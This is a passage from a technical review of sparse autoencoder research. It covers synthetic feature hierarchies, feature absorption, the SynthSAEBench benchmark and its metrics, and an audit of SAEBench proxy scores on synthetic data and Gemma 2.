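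The reconstruction could be so good because between 75 and 123 latents were active at a time, and the vectors have only 64 dimensions. With that many directions to combine, an SAE can build almost any vector without using the right ones. The result shows that explained variance can be close to 1 even when the SAE has learned almost none of the features.

Adding latents improved recovery the most. At one setting, going from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features with a matching latent from 0.1% to 3.6%. A moderate penalty did better than a weak or a strong one. Nesting made little difference, and recovery failed even without nested pairs, so the hierarchy cannot be the main obstacle. The experiment doesn't cleanly measure the effect of nesting, though, because turning a feature into a child also makes it 32 times rarer.

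These results are compatible with those of Chanin and colleagues, whose vectors contained 0.4 features on average and whose directions did not overlap. Plascencia's vectors contained between four and eight features. Plascencia's experiment also used only the oldest SAE design, which has an L1 penalty, and later designs are partly a response to known faults of that penalty. Even so, absorption is a failure of SAEs that have found roughly the right features, and the toy trees make those features easy to find.

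### Why firing together does not make a family

The program that generates a synthetic tree records each feature's parent. Researchers studying an SAE trained on a language model have to infer which latents are parents of which, usually from activation coverage, the share of a latent's firings on which a candidate parent also fires. A child can fire only when its parent does, so a true parent should have coverage near 1.

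*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that unrelated latents can also pass this test. One latent in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small fired on about 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it had perfect coverage of many specific latents. Another latent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired very weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so by coverage a latent for those two words counted as one of its children.

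They therefore add a second condition, that the parent's and child's decoder directions must both point along the true direction of the child's concept. They take this to be the direction of a probe, a linear classifier trained to detect when the child fires. The meaningless latent and the time latent failed this test. Their Tree SAE lets a child latent fire only when its assigned parent does, and it uses a nested loss like the Matryoshka one. It contained many more pairs that met both conditions than other designs did, but it was designed around those conditions, and there was no ground truth to check against.

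A synthetic tree suggests that a true parent could fail the second condition. Suppose $p$ and $c$ are at right angles, as before. The child's probe has to separate $p+c$ from $p$ alone, which differ only along $c$. A probe trained until it separates them as widely as possible will point along $c$, so its similarity to the parent will be 0. A cruder probe, the difference between the average vectors with and without the child, would have a similarity of 0.62 to the parent at Chanin's firing rates. The result therefore depends on how the probe is trained and on whether the child's direction is partly aligned with its parent's. Cao and colleagues could have checked this on a toy tree, but they tested only on the language model.

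### Children with two parents

Trees also allow only one parent per child. In *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026), Shen, Cai and colleagues built a toy model without this limit. It has 24 features in 24 dimensions. Eight features have no parent. Four of these are isolated and fire in 8% of examples, and the other four have children and fire in 20%. Another eight features have one parent and fire in 3% of examples. The last eight have two parents, can fire only when both parents do, and fire in 0.3% of examples. On average, 1.38 features are active per example.

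The score asks for the exact set of parents. The SAE first has to recover the child and all its parents, which means a separate latent for each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. The method must then name exactly the right parents, so naming one of two counts as wrong. Shen and colleagues also prepared 32 false relations that a method should reject:

- 4 pairs that often fire together but are not parent and child. The supposed parent fires in 70% of the child's examples, against 8% overall.
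- 12 links from a feature to a more distant ancestor, such as a grandparent.
- 16 incomplete sets, each naming only one of a child's two parents.

Coverage alone cannot reject the last two kinds, because a grandparent and a single parent both fire every time the child does.

The paper's own method, the Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE), compares whole sets of candidate parents. A set must cover the child's firings and predict the child's contribution to the reconstruction better than smaller or alternative sets do, and the child must still add something beyond what the parents provide. AG-SAE then retrains the SAE using the resulting graph and repeats the process.

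| Method | Features recovered (of 24) | Exact sets: no parent (of 8) | One parent (of 8) | Two parents (of 8) | False relations rejected (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 24 | 8 | 0 | 0 | not applicable |
| Matryoshka SAE | 19 | 8 | 0 | 0 | not applicable |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| HSAE, another tree design | 23 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| AG-SAE | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

The plain and Matryoshka SAEs produce no graph, so their eight correct sets are the features with no parents. Tree SAE and HSAE allow only one parent per child, so they could not have scored in the two-parent column. The one-parent column is the fairest comparison, and these two models found only two of eight there. An SAE can recover every feature and reconstruct the vectors perfectly without revealing how the features are related, as the plain SAE did.

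The plain SAE surprisingly recovered all 24 features, even though it showed absorption in the Matryoshka tree. The 0.80 similarity threshold may be the reason. If the parent and child directions, $p$ and $c$, are at right angles, a fully absorbing latent has a similarity of 0.71 to the child and fails. But Shen and colleagues gave related features correlated directions, and if $p$ and $c$ have a cosine similarity of 0.28 or more, the absorbing latent reaches 0.80 and passes. The count of recovered features therefore can't rule out absorption, though comparing firing records would have shown whether it occurred.

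The correlated directions also help AG-SAE. It predicts the child's contribution from its parents' contributions, which works only if the child's direction overlaps with theirs. If the tree's directions were orthogonal and the SAE's latents perfectly faithful, the true parents' contributions would not help predict the child's, and AG-SAE would reject those parents. Its perfect score applies to one generated graph whose directions suit the method. Repeating the test with orthogonal directions would show how much the score depends on this overlap.

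### Latents, sparsity and firing rates

The toy trees give the SAE as many latents as there are features, which nobody can do for a language model. This difference has misled researchers once. Absorption requires one latent with encoder direction $p-c$ and decoder direction $p$, so a tied SAE, which uses the same direction for both, seems unable to absorb. Tied SAEs appeared to solve the problem in toy models with the right number of latents, but those trained on Gemma 2 still showed something like absorption. According to *Broken Latents*, the toy result fails when the SAE has fewer latents than there are features.

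*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that a large enough SAE recovers parent features lost to absorption. In this account, a small SAE learns one latent for a whole family, a medium one learns a latent for each combination of parent and child, and a large one learns the parent and the children separately. The collapse in HiPACE would then occur in a small SAE and absorption in a medium one. The prediction assumes, among other things, that one child fires at a time and that the strengths of parent and child vary widely enough relative to each other. A tree of on-off features with a single SAE size can't test it.

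The toy trees also fix sparsity in advance, so Bussmann and colleagues could adjust the penalty of their Matryoshka SAE until its L0 matched the true value of 1.23. For a language model the true value is unknown, and the L0 chosen can change whether two features look like a hierarchy. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tracks one parent-child pair in SAEs trained on a language model. When the child fired, the parent also fired 41% of the time at an L0 of 40, which looks like absorption, and 91% of the time at an L0 of 160, which looks like a proper hierarchy.

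Researchers also choose the firing rates. In most of these trees a child never fires without its parent, but real concepts have exceptions. Suppose the child fires alone in a fraction $q$ of its firings. When it does, the absorbing pair represents $c$ with a squared error of at least 1/2. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, absorption still gives a lower average loss when $q/(1-q)<2\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$, this means $q$ must be below about 17%. This fits the finding in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* that absorption also happens with imperfect co-occurrence, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

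Firing rates also determine whether an SAE gets enough examples of a child feature to learn it. The rarest features in Shen's graph fire in 0.3% of examples, or about 30,000 of the 10 million training examples. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would appear about 10 times in the same amount of data.

Finally, the trees in which SAEs recovered the features had at least as many dimensions as features (4 features in 50 dimensions, 20 in 20, and 24 in 24). Plascencia's generator is the only one here that combines a hierarchy with heavy superposition, and on its data the SAEs recovered too few features to show whether they had absorbed the parents.

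## SynthSAEBench, a synthetic model with 16,384 known features

Each research group wrote its own toy tree, so one paper's results are of little use for judging the SAE designs in another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench as a common test that combines hierarchy with superposition on a larger scale. Its standard model, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A single GPU generates about 300,000 activation vectors per second and can train an SAE on them in 15 to 20 minutes.

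### How the program builds an activation vector

The program first samples which features fire. It draws a number for each feature from a standard Gaussian, and the feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set by its intended firing rate. A feature with a 10% rate has a threshold of 1.28, because a standard Gaussian exceeds 1.28 about 10% of the time. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some pairs of features fire together more or less often than they would if they were independent, but the correlations don't change any feature's firing rate.

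A full table of correlations between features would have 268 million entries, so the program derives the correlations from 25 shared random numbers, which each feature combines using its own small weights. Under the standard settings, two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. If two features each fire in 5% of examples, a correlation of +0.05 raises how often they fire together from 0.25% to about 0.31%, so correlation has a mild effect compared with the hierarchy.

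Next, each firing feature gets a strength drawn from its own normal distribution. The mean is 5.0 for the most common feature and falls steadily to 4.0 for the rarest. The spread varies by feature and is usually well under 1.5. Negative draws become zero.

The program then applies the parent-child rule from the roots downwards, so a grandparent that doesn't fire switches off the whole branch below it. Siblings in the standard model are also mutually exclusive, just as a dog can't be both a poodle and a husky. If several children of one parent would fire, the program picks one at random and switches off the others. It then scales the remaining child's strength with its parent's. If "dog" has an average strength of 5 but fires at 6, the program multiplies the strength of "poodle" by 6/5, turning 4.5 into 5.4.

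Finally, the program adds up the weighted directions and a constant offset. The directions are random vectors of length 1 that the program has moved slightly apart. The resulting activation vectors have an average length of 28, roughly the same as at one layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model whose activations also have 768 dimensions.

### The forest, and how often a child can fire

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each root has four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, so each tree has 85 features and the forest has 10,880. The other 5,504 features have neither parents nor children. The roots are the 128 most common features, their children are the next most common, and the features outside the trees are the rarest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso print 10,884 as the size of the forest, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which uses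 the model to audit the scores researchers apply to language-model SAEs, gives the correct figure.

Without a correction, the hierarchy would make children fire much too rarely. Suppose a parent fires in 20% of examples and each of its four children should fire in 2%. If the program sampled a child at 2% and then silenced it whenever the parent was silent, the child would fire in only 0.4% of examples. The program therefore divides the child's target rate by the parent's rate and samples the child at 10%. Mutual exclusion also removes some firings. When the parent is active, an average of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 siblings are sampled alongside each child, so the program multiplies the child's sampling rate by 1.3, to 13%. With all the rules applied, the child fires in about 2.1% of examples, close to the 2% target.

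The correction fails when the intended rates of mutually exclusive children add up to more than the parent's rate. Four such children at 8% each would need 32% of all examples, but they can fire only in the 20% where the parent does, so their average rate can't exceed 5%. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the software's documentation, warns that full compensation may be impossible with mutually exclusive children.

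In SynthSAEBench-16k this is the normal situation. The intended rates follow a power law from 40% down to 0.05%, and a child's rate is usually between a quarter and two fifths of its parent's, so four children need more firings than the parent has. The effect on each level follows from the published settings, if one ignores the weak random correlations:

| Features | Number | Active per example, as intended | Active per example, after the rules |
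|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Children | 512 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | 16.0 | 7.3 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 20.6 | 7.2 |
| Outside any tree | 5,504 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 16,384 | 59 | 34.5 |

The total agrees with the average of 34 active features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured. It also means that most parents rarely fire alone. Apart from the dozen or so most common roots, a parent has an active child in roughly 90% or more of its firings, whereas the parent in the four-feature test of Chanin and colleagues fired alone 80% of the time. The pressure towards feature absorption is therefore unusually strong in SynthSAEBench. It is as if almost every dog had a named breed, so an SAE that absorbed "dog" into its breed latents would lose very little.

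### How much the directions overlap

Since there are 21 features for every dimension, the directions must overlap. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04, but each feature has 16,383 others, and its similarity to the nearest one averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this average to measure superposition. They approximate it as $\sqrt{\ln N/D}$ for $N$ features in $D$ dimensions, which gives only 0.11. Doubling the logarithm gives a much closer value, 0.16.

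Under either formula, overlap depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of features. By their calculation, a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of Google's Gemma-2-2b, would overlap as much as the features in SynthSAEBench. Plascencia's generator had only 4 features per dimension, but with 64 dimensions the typical nearest neighbour was at about 0.37. This overlap may partly explain why those SAEs recovered nothing.

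Because feature directions overlap, projecting an activation vector onto one feature's direction gives that feature's strength plus a little noise from every other active feature. With 34 features active, this noise typically adds up to about 1, positive or negative, compared with a strength of 4 or 5 when the feature fires. A detector with a low threshold will therefore raise many false alarms for rare features.

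### MCC, uniqueness and F1

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It takes the absolute cosine similarity between every latent's decoder direction $w_j$ and every true direction $d_i$, pairs latents with features one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and averages over the pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} |w_j^{\top} d_i|,$$

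where $L$ is the number of latents. Despite the name, this involves no correlation across examples, unlike the MCC that Joshi and colleagues tested.

An SAE with random directions would have an MCC of about 0.15 rather than zero, because every latent is that close to some feature by chance. An SAE in which every latent is an even blend of two features, like the absorbing latents of the toy trees, could score 0.71.

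Uniqueness matches each latent to its nearest feature, without the one-to-one rule. The score is the number of different features matched, divided by the number of latents. If 4,096 latents match only 3,400 different features, uniqueness is 0.83.

The F1 score measures how well each latent detects its nearest feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's firings in which the latent also fires. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. If absorption stops a parent feature's latent from firing in a fifth of the parent's firings, and the latent never fires wrongly, then precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. MCC might not reflect this fault at all, because it uses only the decoder direction.

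All three scores average over latents, so they don't penalize an SAE for features it has no latent for. An SAE that recovered 4,096 rare features would score as well as one that recovered the 4,096 most common features.

### The SAE types

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs:

- The standard L1 SAE is the design Plascencia used. Its penalty tends to shrink latents that ought to fire strongly.
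- BatchTopK has no penalty. For a target L0 of 25 and a batch of 1,024 examples, it keeps the 25,600 strongest activations in the batch and sets the rest to zero, so some examples can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold that it learns in training. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged.
- Matching Pursuit has no separate encoder. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, looks for the best fit to what is left, and repeats this until it has used its quota.
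- The Matryoshka SAE here is a BatchTopK SAE with the nested loss, which has to reconstruct the vector from the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents as well as from all 4,096.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every SAE 4,096 latents and trained it on 200 million vectors. They varied L0 from 15 to 45, with five random seeds at each value. For the L1 and JumpReLU designs, a controller adjusted the penalty during training until L0 reached its target, so all the designs could be compared at equal sparsity.

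### Recovery and reconstruction

The 4,096 commonest features have an average of about 25 active per example, so L0 = 25 is the natural setting for an SAE of this width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these averages:

| SAE | F1 | MCC | Uniqueness | Explained variance | F1 at L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
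| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Standard L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The Matryoshka SAE recovered the features best but was second worst at reconstruction. Matching Pursuit was best at reconstruction but had by far the lowest F1. Results differed by only about 0.01 between seeds, so chance can't explain these gaps. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs on language models, where Matryoshka SAEs did well on tests of their latents despite weaker reconstruction.

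JumpReLU and BatchTopK had a much better F1 at an L0 of 20 than at the true L0 of 25. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. An SAE that folds parent features into their children needs fewer active latents than there are active features, so an L0 of 25 forces some latents to fire when they shouldn't. The Matryoshka SAE, which absorbs less, did slightly better at 25. In general, a higher L0 improved recall and lowered precision, as it does in SAEs trained on language models.

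Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features to find out how well a detector could do. Unlike an SAE, a probe learns from labels that record when the feature fires. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974 on held-out examples. A linear classifier can therefore detect nearly every firing, so the overlap between feature directions does not explain why the best SAE reaches an F1 of only 0.88.

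Explained variance also has a ceiling, because 4,096 latents can't cover 16,384 features. About 25 of the 34 active features have a latent that could represent them, and these are slightly stronger than the rest. An SAE whose latents exactly matched the 4,096 most common features would explain roughly 78% of the variance, or a few points more if its directions tilted towards the features it left out. The Matryoshka SAE's 78% is therefore not a sign of failure. Matching Pursuit's 84% is suspicious because it is higher than the right features would give.

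### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether the extra variance comes from overlap between feature directions. They kept the 16,384 features but changed the number of dimensions from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap rose, explained variance fell for the other four designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, while Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit uses the accidental overlaps to improve its reconstruction without learning the features.

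A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Among 4,096 random, untrained directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given vector has a similarity of about 0.14, and subtracting its contribution removes about 1.9% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this on the remainder 25 times removes nearly 40%. In 256 dimensions the same procedure removes about three quarters, so even an untrained dictionary can reconstruct much of a vector. The other designs choose all their latents in one step from the original vector, so they can't select latents to fit the remainder.

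Refining the choice of latents isn't always harmful, though. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmark in a loop. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One of the changes was an encoder that corrects its first estimate over a few further steps, which Claude adapted from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. Using more than three steps raised explained variance but made the latents track the features less well, much as in Matching Pursuit. Bussmann, who led the work on Matryoshka SAEs, reported an F1 of 0.989 from another method found by Claude agents. It switches off any active latent that isn't needed for the reconstruction.

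These scores show that the gap in F1 was not due to a limit in the data, but they are weaker evidence about language models. Chanin suspected that Claude had partly fitted its changes to this one synthetic model. Early trials on a language model were inconclusive, and the version of the refining encoder that worked best on the benchmark seemed to break there.

MCC is harder to raise. Chanin estimated its ceiling by giving a 4,096-latent decoder the true firing strengths and training only the directions. This decoder reached an MCC of about 0.87. Feature hedging explains at least part of the shortfall from 1. The 4,096 most common features include 1,696 grandchildren whose own children have no latents. If exactly one of a feature's four children is always active with it, at similar strength, the direction that reconstructs best is the feature's own direction plus a quarter of each child's.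 Its cosine similarity to the true direction is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89. The Matryoshka SAE's 0.79 is about nine tenths of the way from the chance level of 0.15 to the 0.87 ceiling, and the L1 SAE's 0.60 is less than two thirds of the way.

### Changing the settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the other settings one at a time, at an L0 of 25 or its equivalent, to see whether the ranking depended on them.

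Stronger correlations between features increased explained variance for every design except Matryoshka, where latents that rarely fired seem to have spoiled the result. F1 fell slightly, which fits earlier work on feature hedging. Varying how many shared random numbers produce the correlations, from 1 to 100, made almost no difference. Lowering all the firing rates together did not change the general pattern.

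The spread of the firing strengths mattered more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave all features the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10. At high values, F1 and explained variance fell for every design, while MCC rose. Features with an average strength of 4 or 5 and a standard deviation of 10 sometimes fire very strongly, which makes their directions easier to find, but they also often fire weakly, and a weak firing looks like noise from overlapping features. The plain L1 SAE had the best MCC under these conditions, and they don't know why. The ranking of the designs on the standard model therefore doesn't entirely hold when the strengths vary more.

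They tried a hierarchy of 128 trees with two children per node and six levels below the root. Each tree has 127 nodes, so 16,256 of the 16,384 features belong to a tree. The Matryoshka SAE again had the highest MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance.

The SynthSAEBench paper did not report a version with no hierarchy, so its ablations don't show how much of the SAEs' poor performance the hierarchy causes. Some of it must have other causes, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features even in a synthetic test without a hierarchy.

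The ablations also keep the number of roots at 128, the size of the smallest nested group in the Matryoshka SAE. The first term of its loss therefore trains 128 latents to reconstruct data whose 128 most common features are exactly the roots. Someone who trains a Matryoshka SAE on a language model has no way to choose a matching size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave the Matryoshka SAE a new auxiliary loss, a term that revives latents that have stopped firing, because it worked better than the usual one on this benchmark. The gap in F1 at an L0 of 25 is large enough that these advantages may not explain all of it, but a forest with, say, 300 roots would be a fairer test.

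### A lower bound on what?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a best-case scenario because the synthetic model stores its features as directions. Poor SAE results on language models are often excused on the grounds that the model may not store its concepts this way. The SAEs still fall short on the benchmark, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs' design and training. The probes support this by showing that the information was available, as do later changes to the SAE that raised F1 on the same data.

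But the benchmark is a best case only in being linear, and some of its other settings are hard. According to the paper's analysis, even ten trillion features in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.1 with their nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. The benchmark's parent features also almost never fire alone, which may not be true of real concepts, since people often write about dogs without naming a breed. A design that fails on SynthSAEBench for either reason could do better on a large language model. Failure on the benchmark therefore implies failure on a real model only if the cause is at least as severe there, which has to be argued case by case.

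The narrow SAE raises a similar problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect every SAE to have fewer latents than a language model has features, and they regard recovering features under that constraint as the task. This is reasonable, but it means that SAEs trained with the usual loss could never reach a perfect MCC, so a score below 1 does not by itself indicate a fault in the design. All their SAEs have 4,096 latents. Training some with 16,384 would separate the errors caused by having too few latents from other errors.

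Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody can check the settings against a real model. The number of features in a language model, the strength of their correlations, the shape of their hierarchy and the degree of superposition are all unknown, and there may be phenomena that nobody has thought to simulate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did match the length of the vectors to Pythia's, but this constrains the settings little. Halving every feature's strength and quadrupling the number of active features would give vectors of about the same length, but a much harder problem for an SAE.

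The best evidence SynthSAEBench offers for its realism is that it reproduces four patterns from language models: Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents, Matching Pursuit does poorly on the same tests, there is a gap between SAEs and supervised probes, and precision trades off against recall as L0 changes. But a very different generator might reproduce them too. The ranking of the designs stayed the same in most of the ablations, so it can't show which of those settings is closest to a real model.

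## Checking language-model scores against known answers

MCC and F1 require the true features, so nobody can calculate them for an SAE trained on a language model. Researchers use proxy scores instead, many of them from SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues. To test these proxies, one can train SAEs on synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, calculate each SAE's proxy score and true recovery, and check whether the two rank the SAEs in the same order. Chanin did this in an audit published in May 2026.

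### Three proxy scores

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, such as whether a text is in French. The procedure picks the latent whose average activation differs most between French and other texts, trains a small classifier on that latent alone, and reports the classifier's accuracy on new texts. A setting called k determines how many latents the classifier uses, up to five in SAEBench.

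Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether related concepts have separate latents. For example, a researcher trains one classifier for each of four professions, such as nurse, teacher, lawyer and journalist, then sets to zero the N latents whose removal most damages the nurse classifier. If the nurse classifier loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the other three lose 2 on average, the score is the difference, 0.18. The final score is the average over the four professions.

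Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE can undo an unwanted association. Train a classifier to recognise doctors from biographies in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. The classifier can't tell profession from gender. Now zero the N latents most associated with gender, and test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

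$$\mathrm{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}}-A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on fair data. If the biased classifier gets 0.60, the fair one 0.95 and the repaired one 0.81, the score is 0.6.

### Features in place of concepts

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering the benchmark's usual five designs at seven values of L0, again with 4,096 latents each. Three degraded controls show how a bad SAE scores. One has random weights, another has random weights and a threshold tuned to give an L0 of about 25, and the third is a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. An oracle, at the other extreme, has the 4,096 most common features as its latents, firing at exactly the right strengths.

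Features in the trees stand in for concepts. For TPP, four sibling features replace the four professions, since siblings share a parent and never fire together. For SCR, Chanin paired features from different trees, which can fire together or apart, as gender and profession can. In the 92 sparse-probing tasks, the probe detects whether a given feature is firing, or whether a combination is, such as either of two features. The combinations are included because a human concept may not match a single feature. "The letter L", for example, might be split into one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter.

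Features outside the 4,096 most common serve as negative controls for sparse probing and TPP. The SAEs presumably have no latents for these features, so proxy scores calculated on them shouldn't reflect SAE quality. SCR has no such control because the rare features almost never fire together.

The table gives the rank correlation between each proxy and MCC over the 35 trained SAEs. It is +1 if the two put the SAEs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With 35 independent SAEs, the correlation for an irrelevant proxy would usually be between about −0.33 and +0.33.

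| Proxy and task | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16), single features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single features with no latent | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500), siblings | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, siblings with no latent | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
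| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best. It tracked MCC on features the SAEs could represent and mostly did not on the controls. But it stops distinguishing between SAEs once they are decent. At k = 16, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The balanced test sets probably explain part of this. Suppose a feature fires in 1% of examples, and its latent always fires with it but also fires in 2% of the other examples. Only a third of the latent's firings coincide with the feature, so its F1 is 0.50. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the same latent's accuracy is 99%.

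At its standard setting, which removes N = 10 latents, TPP had no relation to MCC, and its correlation with F1 was −0.69. It also tracked MCC better on sibling groups that had no latents than on groups that did, the opposite of what should happen. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some mixing between features with and without latents. The number of removed latents may matter too. In a perfect SAE, only four latents distinguish four siblings, and the classifier for one sibling can use the absence of the other three. Removing ten latents could then damage all four classifiers at once. This would not explain why the correlation with MCC improves at N = 500.

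SCR's correlation falls from +0.65 at N = 10 to −0.31 at N = 50 and −0.64 at N = 500. Even at N = 10, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A likely reason is that a perfect SAE stores the unwanted feature in one latent, so most of the other latents the procedure removes are unrelated to it. At N = 500 the procedure removes an eighth of the dictionary, which may well include latents that carry the target. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over dozens of latents gains more from a large N.

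Karvonen and colleagues used N = 20 for their main results, as a practical number for a person to inspect, and reported similar trends from 5 to 50. On the synthetic model, SCR's correlation changes sign within that range. SCR is also sensitive to the batch size used to train its classifier. Over a panel that included the controls and the oracle, raising the batch size from 16 to 64 lowered the correlation from +0.79 to +0.54.

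### The same scores on Gemma 2

Chanin also tested the proxies without ground truth, by following four SAEs on Gemma-2-2b through 1.5 billion tokens of training. The test relies on the assumption that a good score should rise as an SAE trains, which is plausible but not certain because the training loss rewards absorption. Still, the sparse probing score rose throughout for all four SAEs.

The two tests broadly agree on SCR. At N = 50 and above, SCR fell during training for all four SAEs on the real model, and it ranked better SAEs lower on the synthetic model. At N = 10, the real-model test is less favourable to SCR than the synthetic one, because SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

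The two tests of TPP agree less than Chanin's overall verdict suggests. On Gemma, TPP rose during training at N = 10 and fell at N = 50 and above. On the synthetic model, TPP did not correlate with MCC at N = 10 but correlated positively with it at N = 500. No setting of TPP passed both tests, which is reason enough to avoid it, but the settings that passed one test failed the other.

Chanin also used Gemma to measure noise, scoring one fixed SAE five times with different random seeds. TPP at N = 10 averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. At N = 50 it averaged 0.094, and two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the gap to be distinguishable from noise. Sparse probing with five latents varied by only 0.3% of its value. The steadiest version, sae-probes, uses 113 data sets, compared with 5 in the SAEBench original.

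Shuffling the decoder of a Gemma SAE, so that each latent kept its firing pattern but received another latent's direction, reduced TPP and SCR to about zero. The sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, because sparse probing uses only the encoder. MCC uses only the decoder, so sparse probing can track MCC only because training usually improves the encoder and decoder together.

These results matter most to researchers who propose small improvements, because they need to compare similar SAEs. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four. Four of the seven were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents still in use. The other three were two versions of sae-probes and one part of RAVEL, a test of whether changing latents can edit one fact about a city,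 such as its country, without changing others.

The audit also weakens some earlier evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, which Karvonen and colleagues had found best on five of eight SAEBench scores, including SCR and TPP. The argument is somewhat circular, because the case that SynthSAEBench is realistic rested partly on its reproducing the SAEBench ranking, and Chanin then used it to reject two of the scores behind that ranking. The Gemma results reduce this problem because they don't depend on the synthetic model.

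### Changing the generator

Would the correlations hold on a different synthetic model? Chanin tried three variants of SynthSAEBench, training five new SAEs on each:

| Variant | SCR, N = 10 | Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model (35 SAEs) | +0.65 | +0.49 |
| Firing strengths 2.5 times as spread out | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Firing rates halved | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| Firing rates 1.5 times as high | −0.10 | +1.00 |

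SCR's behaviour at large N and its treatment of the oracle are stronger evidence against it than its swing from +0.90 to −0.10. Chanin presents that swing as evidence that SCR is fragile, and as too large for noise in the choice of tasks, but sparse probing swung just as far. Chanin attributes sparse probing's 0.00 to MCC not changing steadily with L0 in that variant. That may be right, but a similar explanation might fit SCR. The comparison also uses only five SAEs, and the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

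The variants revealed a problem with the negative controls. When features fired more often or at more varied strengths, sparse-probing scores on features without latents correlated with MCC at about +0.7 in panels that included the controls and the oracle. Chanin suggests that a classifier can detect such features through other latents that tend to fire with them. A language model may well behave like these variants, so a high sparse-probing score on one doesn't establish that the SAE has a latent for the concept.

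### Partly random SAEs

On Gemma, Chanin's random SAE with a tuned threshold still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, against 0.858 for the trained one. Guessing would give 0.5. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made controls of this kind their main experiment. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B alongside three versions with restricted learning:

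- A frozen decoder, in which every latent keeps a random direction and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder, in which random weights determine what each latent responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
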